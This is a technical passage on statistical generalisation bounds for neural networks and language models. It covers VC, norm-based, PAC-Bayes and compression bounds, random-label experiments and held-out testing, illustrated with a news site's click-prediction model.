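The bound requires a loss between 0 and 1, but log-loss can be arbitrarily large. A model that gives zero probability to an event too rare to appear in its training data has an infinite expected loss, so no finite bound on the gap can hold for it. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, include unbounded loss and the number of parameters among the reasons why classical bounds are often vacuous for language models.

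The usual remedy is to clip the predictions. If the site raises probabilities below 1% to 1% and lowers those above 99% to 99%, the loss on any outcome is at most $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. The finite-class bound then applies if it is multiplied by the range of the loss, which raises the encoder's bound from 191 to about 880 nats per prediction. For the bound to limit the gap to the regret guarantee's threshold of 0.0004 nats, the site would need about $5\times10^{16}$ articles.

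Clipping also increases the loss on articles with very low click rates. An article with a true click rate of 0.5% would get a prediction of at least 1%, which adds 0.0015 nats per view, nearly four times that threshold. A site could clip at 0.01% instead, but this would double the range of the loss and so quadruple the number of articles needed.

### Other ways to measure a class of models

Counting bits treats two models as different even if they make the same predictions. Learning theorists have tried to improve on this by measuring which predictions a class of models can make.

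The *VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension* of a class of yes-or-no models is the largest number of examples for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. If this dimension is $d$, the class can produce at most $(en/d)^d$ patterns on $n$ examples when $n\ge d$, so $d\ln(en/d)$ replaces $\ln M$ in the bound, up to constants. The bound then applies even to infinite classes. But according to *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data* (2017), earlier work found that a network's VC dimension grows in proportion to its number of parameters. Large networks have far more parameters than training examples, so the bound is again vacuous.

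*Rademacher complexity* measures how well a class can fit pure noise on the inputs in the training set. Toss a fair coin for each input $x_i$ to get a random label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, find the model $h$ in the class $\mathcal H$ that agrees best with these labels, and average over all the ways the coins could fall:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_n(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i h(x_i)\right].$$

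For yes-or-no predictions, the bound on the gap between the error rates on training data and new data is the complexity of the model class plus a small allowance for chance. A class that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, which makes the bound useless because the gap can never exceed 1.

*Norm-based bounds* measure the size of the weights instead of their number. Two well-known examples, from 2017 and 2018, limit the gap for a network with $K$ layers of width $h$ to the order of

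$$\frac{B\,K\sqrt h}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{k=1}^{K}\lVert W_k\rVert_2\;\times\;\text{dist}.$$

Here $B$ is the largest input size, and the margin $\gamma$ is how far the score for the correct answer must exceed the next highest score. The spectral norm $\lVert W_k\rVert_2$ is the most that layer $k$ can stretch its input, and dist measures how far training moved the weights from their starting values. The stretching factors multiply, so five layers that each stretch by a factor of 3 contribute a factor of 243.

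Bounds based on the norm of a model's weights can explain generalisation when bounds based on counting parameters cannot. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Its VC bound gets worse as the number of input dimensions grows, but a norm-based bound does not depend explicitly on dimension and can explain why the classifier still works. Yet doubling all the weights after training would double the norm without changing any classification. The norm is a by-product of training on particular data and does not itself cause errors.

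*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) describes VC and norm-based bounds as vacuous by orders of magnitude for real networks. PAC-Bayes bounds, which depend on how much training changed the model, and compression bounds, which depend on how small a file the model fits into, can be tighter.

### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) showed that better constants alone would not fix these bounds.

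"Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization" (Zhang et al., 2017) took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten categories, and replaced the labels with random ones. A network with 1.65 million parameters still learned to reproduce the random label of every training image. On test images it scored 9.8%, about what guessing would achieve. When trained in the same way on the true labels, it again fitted every training image but scored 85.75% on the test images. The gap between training and test accuracy was 90 percentage points with random labels and 14 with true ones.

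Any bound that depends only on the class of models, the training procedure and the number of examples gives the same value for both sets of labels. That value must be at least 0.90 to be valid for the random labels, so it can't be lower for the true ones, where the gap was 0.14. This rules out bounds based on VC dimension, the Rademacher complexity of the whole class of networks, or *uniform stability*. Uniform stability measures how much a trained model can change when one training example is replaced, and it doesn't depend on the labels.

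*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment counts against the reply that training uses only a small, simple part of what the network could represent. If the models that training can reach formed a simple class, the gap between training and test error would be small for any labels. Random labels force a high test error, so the training error would also be high, but it was close to zero.

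The result also held on ImageNet, a larger data set, where a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories. It still fitted 91.2% with dropout and weight decay, two standard *regularisers* (techniques for discouraging overfitting). Networks also fitted images of pure noise. When trained on the true labels, the ImageNet network got 77.8% of test images right with regularisers and 59.8% without them, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Regularisation helped, but it can't be the main reason why the network generalised.

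Zhang, Bengio and colleagues also prove that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct inputs of $d$ numbers each. For 10,000 headlines, each represented by 768 numbers, that is 20,768 weights. A 66-million-parameter encoder may therefore have ample capacity to memorise the click rate of every past headline.

The experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the trained weights. After 2016, many researchers tried to prove such bounds, often using weight norms, hoping that training on true labels leads to simpler solutions.

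### Bounds that grow with more data

A useful bound should fall as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that several of the newer bounds rose instead. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, updating the weights after each example. They stopped training when the network classified 99% of the training examples correctly by a fixed margin.

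Test error fell in proportion to $n^{-0.43}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, but the norms grew, and the norm-based bounds grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. At these rates, sixteen times as much data would cut the test error to less than a third while multiplying the bound by more than six. The older VC-type bounds at least fall with more data, whereas the newer ones replace the parameter count with norms, which depend on how much data the network has had to fit. The problem was less severe with larger batches of examples per update, so the growth is not universal.

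Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to *uniform convergence*, the method behind nearly all these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and expected loss for every model in a class at once, as the union bound does. They prove that in some cases this method can't give a useful bound even when the class is shrunk to only the models that training produces.

In the simplest case, each input has a few informative coordinates, which point in opposite directions for the two classes, and far more coordinates that contain only noise. Training adds up the examples, each multiplied by its label of $+1$ or $-1$, so the resulting weights contain the informative direction plus a copy of the noise in every training example. On a training example, the informative direction contributes 4 to the score for the correct class, and the example's own noise contributes about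 32. On a new example, the informative direction still contributes 4, but the memorised noise contributes almost nothing if the noise coordinates far outnumber the training examples, so the classifier is nearly always right.

Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example, while leaving the labels alone, gives a data set exactly as probable as the original. But the score on each example is now about $4-32=-28$, so the classifier gets every one wrong. A uniform bound must hold for nearly all likely data sets, each paired with every model that training could produce from any of them. It must therefore cover this classifier on the altered data, where the expected error is close to 0 and the measured error is 1. So the bound must be close to 1, although the real gap between training and test error is close to 0.

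Nagarajan and Kolter found the same behaviour in a neural network with 100,000 hidden units. They trained it to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell as they raised the number of training examples from about 4,000 to 65,000. They then moved each training point onto the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified every moved point.

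In both cases, the measured error on the altered data is far above the expected error, which does no harm to someone relying on the classifier. The proof would not apply to a bound that limited only how far the expected error could exceed the measured error, but Nagarajan and Kolter know of no simple way to make existing techniques one-sided. They also allow that uniform convergence may work for networks trained with explicit regularisation. They only conjecture that ordinary deep networks share the pattern of simple behaviour overall and memorised detail around the training points.

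In ordinary classification, a class of models is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) argues that uniform convergence can still fail to explain why neural networks generalise, because learnability requires success on every possible distribution, whereas the puzzle about neural networks concerns a particular training procedure on particular data.

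### Whether the measures rank networks correctly

Even a bound in the hundreds could help an engineer choose between two networks, if the one with the lower bound usually had the smaller generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings, including depth, width, learning rate and batch size, and trained a network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 2,187 combinations. Repeats and a second image set brought the total above 10,000 networks. They stopped training each network at the same low loss, so that differences in how well the networks fit the training data would not explain differences in the gap.

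They then used Kendall's rank correlation to compare more than 40 complexity measures with the observed gaps. The correlation is 1 if a measure puts every pair of networks in the right order, $-1$ if it puts every pair in the wrong order, and about 0 if it guesses at random.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.54 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.26 |
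| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.29 |
| Path norm (weights multiplied along each route through the network) | 0.37 |
| Sharpness (sensitivity of training error to changes in the weights) | 0.40 |
| Sharpness, with changes scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 |
| The true gap with a little random noise added | 0.71 |

The spectral-norm bound ordered only about 23% of network pairs correctly, so the reverse ranking would have been much more accurate. VC dimension and parameter count failed mainly because both increase with depth, while deeper networks in this collection tended to have smaller generalisation gaps. The best sharpness measure ordered about 74% of pairs correctly.

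A moderate correlation can be misleading. Jiang and colleagues calculate that a measure that ranked networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would reach a correlation of 0.36. They therefore also varied one setting at a time and averaged the results. On that test the depth measure fell to 0.11, while path norm scored 0.31 and the best sharpness measure scored 0.52.

Dziugaite and colleagues object to the averaging, because a theory that explains generalisation shouldn't fail badly under ordinary changes of setting. They compared 24 measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks that differed in only one setting, such as depth, and used several random starts for each comparison. They discarded comparisons in which the difference in generalisation gap was too small to distinguish from noise. This removed over 90% of those that varied width, because width hardly affected the gap.

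Each of the 24 measures predicted the wrong direction on every run for at least one change of setting. Most were right about the effect of more training data, though some norm-based measures got this wrong for small, shallow networks. Most failed to predict the effect of changing depth. Several PAC-Bayes measures did well in a large share of cases.

Judging a measure by its worst case is a strict test, and Dziugaite and colleagues accept that a useful theory may have a limited scope. Both studies used fairly small image classifiers. Neither tested sequence models or log-loss on new tasks, so a measure that ranks image classifiers well may still fail on click models.

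Of two models, the one with the larger weight norm can have the lower test error. When Zhang, Bengio and colleagues added a preprocessing step to a simple classifier of handwritten digits, the norm of its weights rose from about 220 to 390 and its test error halved.

### What training data alone can't reveal

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask whether a better formula could solve the problem. They call a bound *uniformly tight* if it is close to the true loss for every training procedure and every data distribution. They prove that, for networks with too much capacity for their data, no bound that depends only on the class of models, the training set and the trained model is uniformly tight.

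An example shows the idea behind the proof. A model labels 20,000 headlines as successes or failures, and it gets all 10,000 headlines in its training set right. In one case, its labels for the other 10,000 are also right. In a second case, those labels are no better than guesses and half are wrong, so its error over all 20,000 is 25%. The model and the training set are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only these must give the same estimate. The best compromise, 12.5%, is off by 12.5 percentage points in each case.

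The general theorem applies when a class has a VC dimension at least twice the number of examples. Any such estimate is then wrong by about one-eighth or more for at least 49% of combinations of training procedure and distribution.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that if a training procedure learns some kinds of data well, no formula can estimate its error accurately on all kinds, even a formula designed for that procedure. In one example with 11 possible labels, a model's error is either 0 or about 91%. No formula can estimate that error to within 45 percentage points more than 60% of the time, and choosing between the two values by coin toss succeeds 50% of the time.

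Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that the practical meaning of these theorems is open to dispute. The 49% gives equal weight to all possible labellings, and almost all of them are as patternless as random labels, unlike the labels on real headlines. A bound could be tight for real data and loose elsewhere, and that would be good enough for a site. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for large networks state which distributions or training procedures it is meant for. The theorems also don't apply to a test on held-out records, which supply the missing information directly.

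### Three separate complaints

A bound can give vacuous numbers, produce wrong rankings or rely on unrealistic assumptions. It can have any one of these faults without the others, although critics often treat them as one problem.

Multiplying a good bound by 1,000 makes it vacuous but leaves its ranking of networks unchanged, so Jiang and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues could test rankings even though nearly all the bounds they drew on were vacuous. Conversely, the bound of 0.92 for the site's final layer is non-vacuous because it is below 1, but it is the same for every setting of the 1,538 weights, so it can't help anyone choose between them. An engineer can choose between two networks using only a correct ranking, but needs a small bound to decide whether to switch a system on.

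The bounds differ widely in what they assume. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) compares recent approaches. Some require a loss that changes only gradually with the network's output, and others require a model that compresses well. Several apply only to a network with randomness added to its weights. Nagarajan and Kolter note that some bounds for two-layer networks need an unusually small learning rate or large batches. A low error bound proved for a compressed or randomised network does not guarantee low error for the original network that a site runs.

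Zhang, Cai and colleagues say they don't characterise offline training because loose bounds lead to unrealistic conditions, which combines two of these complaints. The finite-class bound is loose, but its assumptions are mild, and the regret theorems already assume that past tasks are independent. The only unrealistic condition is the number of articles it requires, which follows from the looseness. The impossibility theorems suggest that a much tighter bound would need a stronger assumption, for example that similar headlines attract similar click rates. The site would then need evidence that this is true of its own readers.

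## Recent bounds that do say something, and what they certify

The finite-class bound gives every model in a class the same penalty, so a network with 66 million weights has a penalty of 191 even if training has barely changed it. Newer bounds give each model its own penalty, which is small if the model has a short description in a code that the engineer fixed before seeing the data. Since 2017, researchers have used this idea to prove meaningful limits on the loss of image classifiers and language models, though usually for an altered version of the network.

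### A penalty for each model

Before looking at the data, the engineer gives each possible model $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1. These weights are the *prior*. The union bound doesn't require an equal chance of failure for every model, so the proof allots model $h$ a share $\delta P(h)$ of the total failure probability $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model then satisfies

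$$L-\hat L\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

for a loss between 0 and 1. Equal weights of $1/M$ give back the finite-class bound. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that the prior need not be correct or play any part in training. A poor choice only makes the bound looser.

*Compression bounds* base the prior on file size. If a fixed code stores the model in $b$ bits, $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $b\ln 2+2\ln b$, where the second term accounts for encoding the file's length. The engineer trains a network by any method, compresses it, and puts the compressed network's training loss and file size into the formula.

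*PAC-Bayes bounds* apply to a probability distribution $Q$ over networks. They limit the average loss of a network drawn at random from $Q$. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version:

$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[L]\;\le\;\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}[\hat L]+\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt n}{\delta}}{2n}}.$$

The KL divergence replaces the description length. Suppose a fraction $v$ of the networks in the prior fit the data well, and $Q$ picks one of these at random. The divergence is then $\ln(1/v)$, however many weights each network has. If many settings of the weights do equally well, none of them has to be specified precisely.

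### Why a large network can have a short description

Before training, a network of any size can be described very briefly by its architecture and the seed of the random number generator that produced its weights. A description of the trained network only has to add what training changed.

An engineer can limit that addition directly. One method sets the final weights to the random starting weights plus a fixed random matrix multiplied by a short list of trained numbers. A seed reproduces the starting weights and the matrix, so the file only needs to hold the seed and the list. With 1,000 trained numbers at 4 bits each and 10,000 past articles, the penalty is about 0.37, whether the network has a million weights or a billion. The prior can also include a public text encoder, provided its makers finished training it before the site collected its data.

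Networks trained in the ordinary way also tend to be compressible. Wilson attributes this to simple solutions taking up most of the space of weights that fit the data, with a share that grows with the size of the network. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until a draw fitted the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as trained ones. He also reports that larger networks often take up less memory after compression than smaller ones, but calls the reason an open question.

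### Image classifiers

In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound for a neural network on the MNIST digits. They searched for a distribution over weights that kept both the training error and the divergence low. Wilson notes that the bound was vacuous when the labels were noisy, so unlike the class-wide bounds in the previous section, it differed between real and noisy labels. The bound applies only to a network whose weights are drawn at random from that distribution.

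*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* used the code length of compressed networks to extend such results to a data set of more than a million images. Later work made the bounds much tighter. Wilson cites a 2022 result that, with at least 95% probability, bounds the error of a network with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10 at 16.6%. An engineer could act on that figure, since guessing among the ten categories gives an error of 90%.

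### Language models, document by document

Bounds are harder to prove for language models, because their log-loss has no upper limit and the words of a document depend on one another. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) handled the dependence between words by counting each document as one example. They limited the loss by mixing the model's predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If a tenth of the mixture is uniform and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), every token has a probability of at least 1 in 500,000, so the loss on each token is at most 13.1 nats.

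Treating each document as one example leaves few examples, so researchers trained only a short list of numbers, from which a fixed formula generated the changes to the weights. This gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models, including some with more than 800 million parameters. Larger models had better bounds.

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these extremely compressed models produced ungrammatical text. The guarantee holds for these models but not for the uncompressed model, which a developer would want to use.

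### Language models, token by token

The 2024 paper counts tokens instead of documents. Its proof uses a *martingale* inequality, which allows each outcome to depend on earlier ones. The inequality compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the preceding text.

With so many more examples, mild compression is enough. Lotfi and colleagues obtained non-vacuous bounds for published versions of LLaMA2 with each weight rounded to between 2 and 4 bits. These models have up to 70 billion parameters and write good text. At 2 bits per weight, the largest model takes about 97 billion nats to describe. The data set has 1.2 trillion tokens, so the penalty is about a fifth of the range of the loss.

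The resulting guarantee is weaker because it covers only contexts already in the data, with the next token drawn afresh. Lotfi and colleagues reply that many different words can follow the same text, so a model can't do well by memorising the one that did. They also estimated the loss on these redrawn tokens for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. The correlation supports using this loss as a measure of model quality, but doesn't extend the proof to new text.

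A news site needs a guarantee that covers new headlines, but if it counts clicks as the examples, it can certify a model that has learned nothing about headlines. Suppose the model is just a table of the click rates of 10,000 past articles, stored at five bits each. The table is useless for new headlines, but its description is only 50,000 bits long, so with five million clicks as the examples, its penalty is only 0.06 of the range of the loss. This guarantee is correct, because the table would predict well for new visitors to the old articles. With articles as the examples, the penalty is 1.3 times the range, and the bound is vacuous.

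### A bound that tightens as models grow

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improve the token-level bound and study how it changes with the size of the model. Theirs has the form

$$L_{\text{q}}\;\le\;\hat L+C\ln V+\Sigma\sqrt{C}+\sqrt{2C}+(\hat L_{\text{rounded}}-\hat L).$$

Here $L_{\text{q}}$ is the expected loss of a rounded and smoothed version of the model, and $\hat L$ is the original model's training loss. $C$ is the length of the description in nats per training token, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary, so $\ln V$ is the loss from guessing uniformly. $\Sigma$ measures how widely the loss on individual tokens varies around its expected value under the model. The term $\sqrt{2C}$ is the loss added by smoothing, and the final bracket is the loss added by rounding the weights.

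In earlier token-level bounds, the main penalty was proportional to the square root of $C$. In Finzi and colleagues' bound, it is proportional to $C$ itself, which is smaller when $C$ is below 1. They achieve this by accounting for the variation in the loss, since an average is more reliable when the losses vary less.

They consider models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computation. At a fixed number of bits per weight, $C$ is then the same for models of every size. In a typical case, with 3 bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000, $C$ is about 1/9. The term $C\ln V$ is then about 1.2 nats. Smoothing adds 0.47, rounding 0.1 and variation 0.03, for a total of about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11.

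As models grow, $\Sigma$ and the rounding error fall, so the bound gets tighter. In tests on the Pythia family of language models, $\Sigma$ followed the curve $0.27+8337N^{-0.54}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. At the 4 bits per weight used in those tests, going from 70 million to 7 billion parameters lowers the variation term by less than 0.2 nats. The two largest terms, which make up most of the penalty at about 2 nats together, don't change.

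Finzi and colleagues also argue that $C$ itself should fall. They consider sending the training data to someone who has an identical untrained network. The sender encodes each token using the current network's predictions, and both networks then train on it. The receiver ends up with the data and the trained model, and the length of the message is the area under the training-loss curve. Subtracting the length of the data encoded with the final model leaves an estimate of the information that training put into the weights.

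For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of model size. The data grow in proportion to model size, so the information per token falls. The resulting bound is looser than the one based on file size for the tested models, but the curves suggest it will become tighter between 20 and 30 billion parameters.

This version is less secure as a proof because the subtraction needs a lower limit on the second code length but uses an estimate instead. The predicted rate of improvement also assumes that the training loss continues to follow a fitted power law. This attempt to explain scaling laws therefore depends on a scaling law, and can't independently confirm that it will hold.

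### Guarantees for the original network

Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of the original network by training a simpler *surrogate* that has a tight bound of its own, then measuring how often the two disagree on fresh inputs. If the surrogate errs on at most 10% of inputs and disagrees with the original on at most 3%, the original errs on at most 13%. Their experiments include DistilBERT, a small text encoder, and GPT-2 classifying product reviews.

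For classification error, the fresh inputs don't need labels. This would suit a news site, which has tomorrow's headlines before it has clicks on them. But the site would still need a good bound for the surrogate, computed from its past articles. Some other losses need labelled data to measure the disagreement, and with such data an engineer could test the original network directly.

Than and Phan claim a bound for the original network rather than a surrogate. They divide the space of images into 200 regions and calculate a penalty from the number of training images in each. For 30 ImageNet classifiers, the resulting upper bounds on error range from about 30% to 56%.

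This claim conflicts with a known experimental result. The penalty is the same for every network, and in their results with randomly placed regions it is 36.7 percentage points. The network that Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8%, so the formula would limit its true error to 41.5%, but it was actually about 99.9%. The theorem supposedly covers any trained network and any distribution of independent examples, so either it needs a further condition or its proof contains a mistake. Bazinet and colleagues classify bounds of this type as vacuous.

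Another option is to leave the network's weights fixed and apply the bound only to its *prompt*, the text that tells it what to do. Madras and colleagues searched for the best prompt for using Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments were hate speech. Their prior was the probability that a language model gives to the prompt's wording. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" has a negative log probability of 17.4 nats when the prior includes a short description of the task. With 160 labelled comments, its error bound was 46.8%, at 90% confidence, and its test error was 11.2%. A longer prompt, chosen only for its accuracy on the training comments, had a negative log probability of 83.3 nats, a bound of 163% and a test error of 14.1%.

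A site could use the same idea by choosing among a few ways of querying a fixed model. With 10,000 articles and a complexity term of 17.4 nats for the choice, the penalty is about 0.03 for a loss between 0 and 1. The guarantee would hold only if the model had not been trained on those articles' click records.

### How calibration decides whether a bound is vacuous

In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) measure the complexity of a model's internal activity instead of its weights. They use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a combination of *features* from a large dictionary, and keep only the 64 strongest features for each input.

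They run the model on calibration text and collect every feature that appears into a pool. They then measure the loss on 70,000 other sequences, using only features from the pool. The bound adds three penalties to this loss. The first is for the number of pools they could have chosen, and the second is for the difference between the original model and the version rebuilt from features. The third is the largest possible loss multiplied by the *mismatch rate*, the share of inputs that activate a feature outside the pool.

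| Model | Calibration tokens | Measured loss (bits) | Mismatch rate | Bound (bits) | Guessing (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 200,000 | 7.37 | 1.2% | 14.84 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2 Small | 32,000 | 7.37 | 32.9% | 20.11 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 200,000 | 6.43 | 0.4% | 13.60 | 17.97 |
| Gemma-2B | 32,000 | 6.44 | 10.0% | 15.42 | 17.97 |

The measured loss hardly depends on the amount of calibration text. For GPT-2 Small, the largest possible loss is about 16.6 bits, so a mismatch rate of 32.9% adds 5.5 bits to the bound, while a rate of 1.2% adds only 0.2. That difference alone makes the bound vacuous. With little calibration text, the pool lacks features that ordinary new text often activates. Gemma-2B is larger, but its features recur more consistently, so a small sample of text is enough to find nearly all the features needed.

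Even the better GPT-2 bound is only 0.78 bits below guessing. Much of its penalty comes from an approximation in the formula. The pool contains nearly all of the dictionary's features (24,399 of 24,576). The formula puts the logarithm of the number of possible pools of this size at about 24,600 nats, but the exact value is about 1,050. Using the exact value would lower the bound to around 9.3 bits.

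Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the fixed model would give a tighter result. With 70,000 sequences, the penalty would be about 0.08 bits instead of 7.5. They prefer their own bound because it relates the loss to the model's internal structure. But both approaches treat the model as fixed before the evaluation text arrives, so neither explains how training on other text produced a low loss.

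### The distance from the regret threshold

The guarantees differ in what they cover, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

| Bound | Network covered | Loss | Sampling assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | One with random weights | Classification error | Independent images |
| Lotfi and colleagues, by document | Heavily compressed and smoothed | Log-loss per token, averaged over a document | Independent documents |
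| Lotfi and colleagues, by token | Rounded and smoothed | Log-loss on the next token | Contexts from the data, next token redrawn |
| Finzi and colleagues | Rounded and smoothed | Log-loss on the next token | Contexts from the data, next token redrawn |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Original, through a surrogate | Classification error and some other losses | Independent examples, plus fresh inputs |
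| Than and Phan | Original, if the theorem is correct | Classification error | Independent images |
| Madras and colleagues | Fixed model with a chosen prompt | Classification error | Independent labelled comments |
| Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal | Original with smoothed predictions | Log-loss over 32 tokens | Independent sequences from one collection |

For ten articles and 500 visitors, the regret theorem is vacuous unless the excess loss is below 0.0004 nats per outcome. The typical penalty in Finzi and colleagues' bound is 1.8 nats per token, which is 4,500 times that threshold. For GPT-2 Small, the penalty in the feature-based bound is about 5.2 nats, or 13,000 times the threshold.

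Predicting one of 50,000 tokens is harder than predicting a click, so a fairer comparison divides each figure by the loss from random guessing. The 1.8 nats are about 16% of that loss for tokens, and the 0.0004 nats are 0.06% of it for clicks, so the penalty is still nearly 300 times too large. The penalty also comes from a token-level bound, whereas the regret theorem requires accuracy on new articles, which the document-level bound matches more closely.

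With 10,000 articles and predictions clipped at 1% and 99%, the penalty would be about 0.15 nats even for a choice that takes 17.4 nats to describe. A model fixed in advance needs no description, so its penalty would be about 0.06 nats at 95% confidence. Neither is close to the threshold. Even a tight bound would limit only the expected loss, not the excess loss.

### Explaining generalisation and certifying a model

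Wilson defends these bounds as explanations. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had concluded from their random-label experiments that no known formal measure showed large networks to be simple. Wilson replies that description length does, and that the mathematics behind it is decades old. In his view, a model can be flexible enough to fit anything and still generalise, as long as it favours simple solutions. His example is a high-order polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher powers, which fits a straight line to data that lie on one but can also fit pure noise.

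The random-label experiment shows why description length is a better candidate than the size of the class. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten categories must contain all the information in those labels, about 166,000 bits. With 50,000 examples, its penalty is about 1.07, which makes the bound vacuous. True labels follow patterns that a much shorter description can capture. The argument requires only a larger penalty for memorised noise than for learned patterns, so a bound can help explain generalisation even if it is too loose to certify a model.

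The token-level study by Lotfi and colleagues adds some experimental support for Wilson's account. As they compressed models further, the models' ability to recall memorised facts deteriorated faster than their ability to recognise structured patterns. The account would predict this if models use those patterns to handle new data.

These bounds only partly explain why networks generalise. Although a short description guarantees a small generalisation gap, a network with a long description may also have a small gap, for reasons its file size doesn't capture. A bound that requires heavy compression accounts only for the abilities the network keeps after compression. And if networks generalise because training finds compressible solutions, we still need to explain why training finds them. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that their information argument lets them infer low complexity from the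 training curve but doesn't explain the curve.

This also limits how much the bounds help with the missing step in the regret theorems. An engineer can calculate the bounds only after training a network, because they require the measured training loss and description length. They don't prove that training on a site's next three months of records will make either quantity small.

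## Testing on past tasks held back from training

Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds are loose because they rely on the model's loss on the same articles it was trained to fit. A site can avoid this problem by keeping some past articles out of training and measuring the loss on those. This guarantee is far tighter, but it still falls short of what the regret theorems need, partly because of sampling error and partly because nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

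### A bound that ignores the size of the model

Suppose the site finishes training before it looks at $n$ held-out articles. The model is then fixed in advance as far as those articles are concerned, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, with no union bound over all the models that training might have produced. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L-\hat L\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

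where $\hat L$ is now the average loss on the held-out articles. Each article counts as one example, and its loss is an average over its visitors.

Cai and colleagues held out 2,280 articles. For a loss between 0 and 1, the margin at 95% confidence is $\sqrt{\ln 20/4560}$, or about 0.026. This margin is the same for a model with 17 weights as for the text encoder with 66 million weights, whose finite-class bound was 191.

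For log-loss with predictions clipped at 1% and 99%, the margin is 4.6 times as large, or 0.12 nats per outcome. That is about 300 times the regret theorem's threshold of 0.0004 nats. The margin shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the site would need about 200 million held-out articles to reduce it to the threshold.

### Variance and paired comparisons

Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which every article's loss is at one end of the range or the other. Real losses vary much less. If true click rates again follow the Beta distribution with $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=48$, then for the model that predicts a 4% click rate for every article, an article's average loss over 500 visitors could be anywhere from 0.04 to 3.22 nats, but its standard deviation across articles is only 0.09 nats.

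The *empirical Bernstein bound* takes advantage of this by using the measured variance $V$ of the articles' losses:

$$L-\hat L\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7R\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

Here $R$ is the range of the loss. For the 4% model and 2,280 articles, the margin falls from 0.081 nats under Hoeffding's inequality to 0.017. Most of the 0.017 comes from the second term, which allows for rare large losses that the sample may have missed. The usual normal approximation has no such term and gives 0.003, still about eight times the regret threshold.

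A site can compare two models much more precisely than it can measure either one's loss, by scoring both on the same articles and averaging the differences. An article with unusually many clicks raises both losses, so most of the variation cancels. For example, a model that predicts 5% for every article has a loss 0.0011 nats higher than the 4% model. The standard deviation of the difference across articles is only 0.0067 nats, so the normal margin is about 0.0002. The test can therefore show which model is better, even though it measures each one's loss only to within 0.003. The empirical Bernstein bound gives a margin of 0.0013, which is slightly larger than the difference, so confirming the result with that bound would take somewhat more articles.

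### The unknown floor

A paired comparison can therefore detect differences smaller than the regret threshold. But the theorem concerns the difference between the model and the true distribution, and the site can't run the true distribution on its articles. If a new model beats the old one by 0.001 nats, the old one has an excess loss of at least 0.001, give or take the margin, but the new model's excess loss is still unknown. Such comparisons can show that a model is too far from the best possible loss, but they can't show that it is close.

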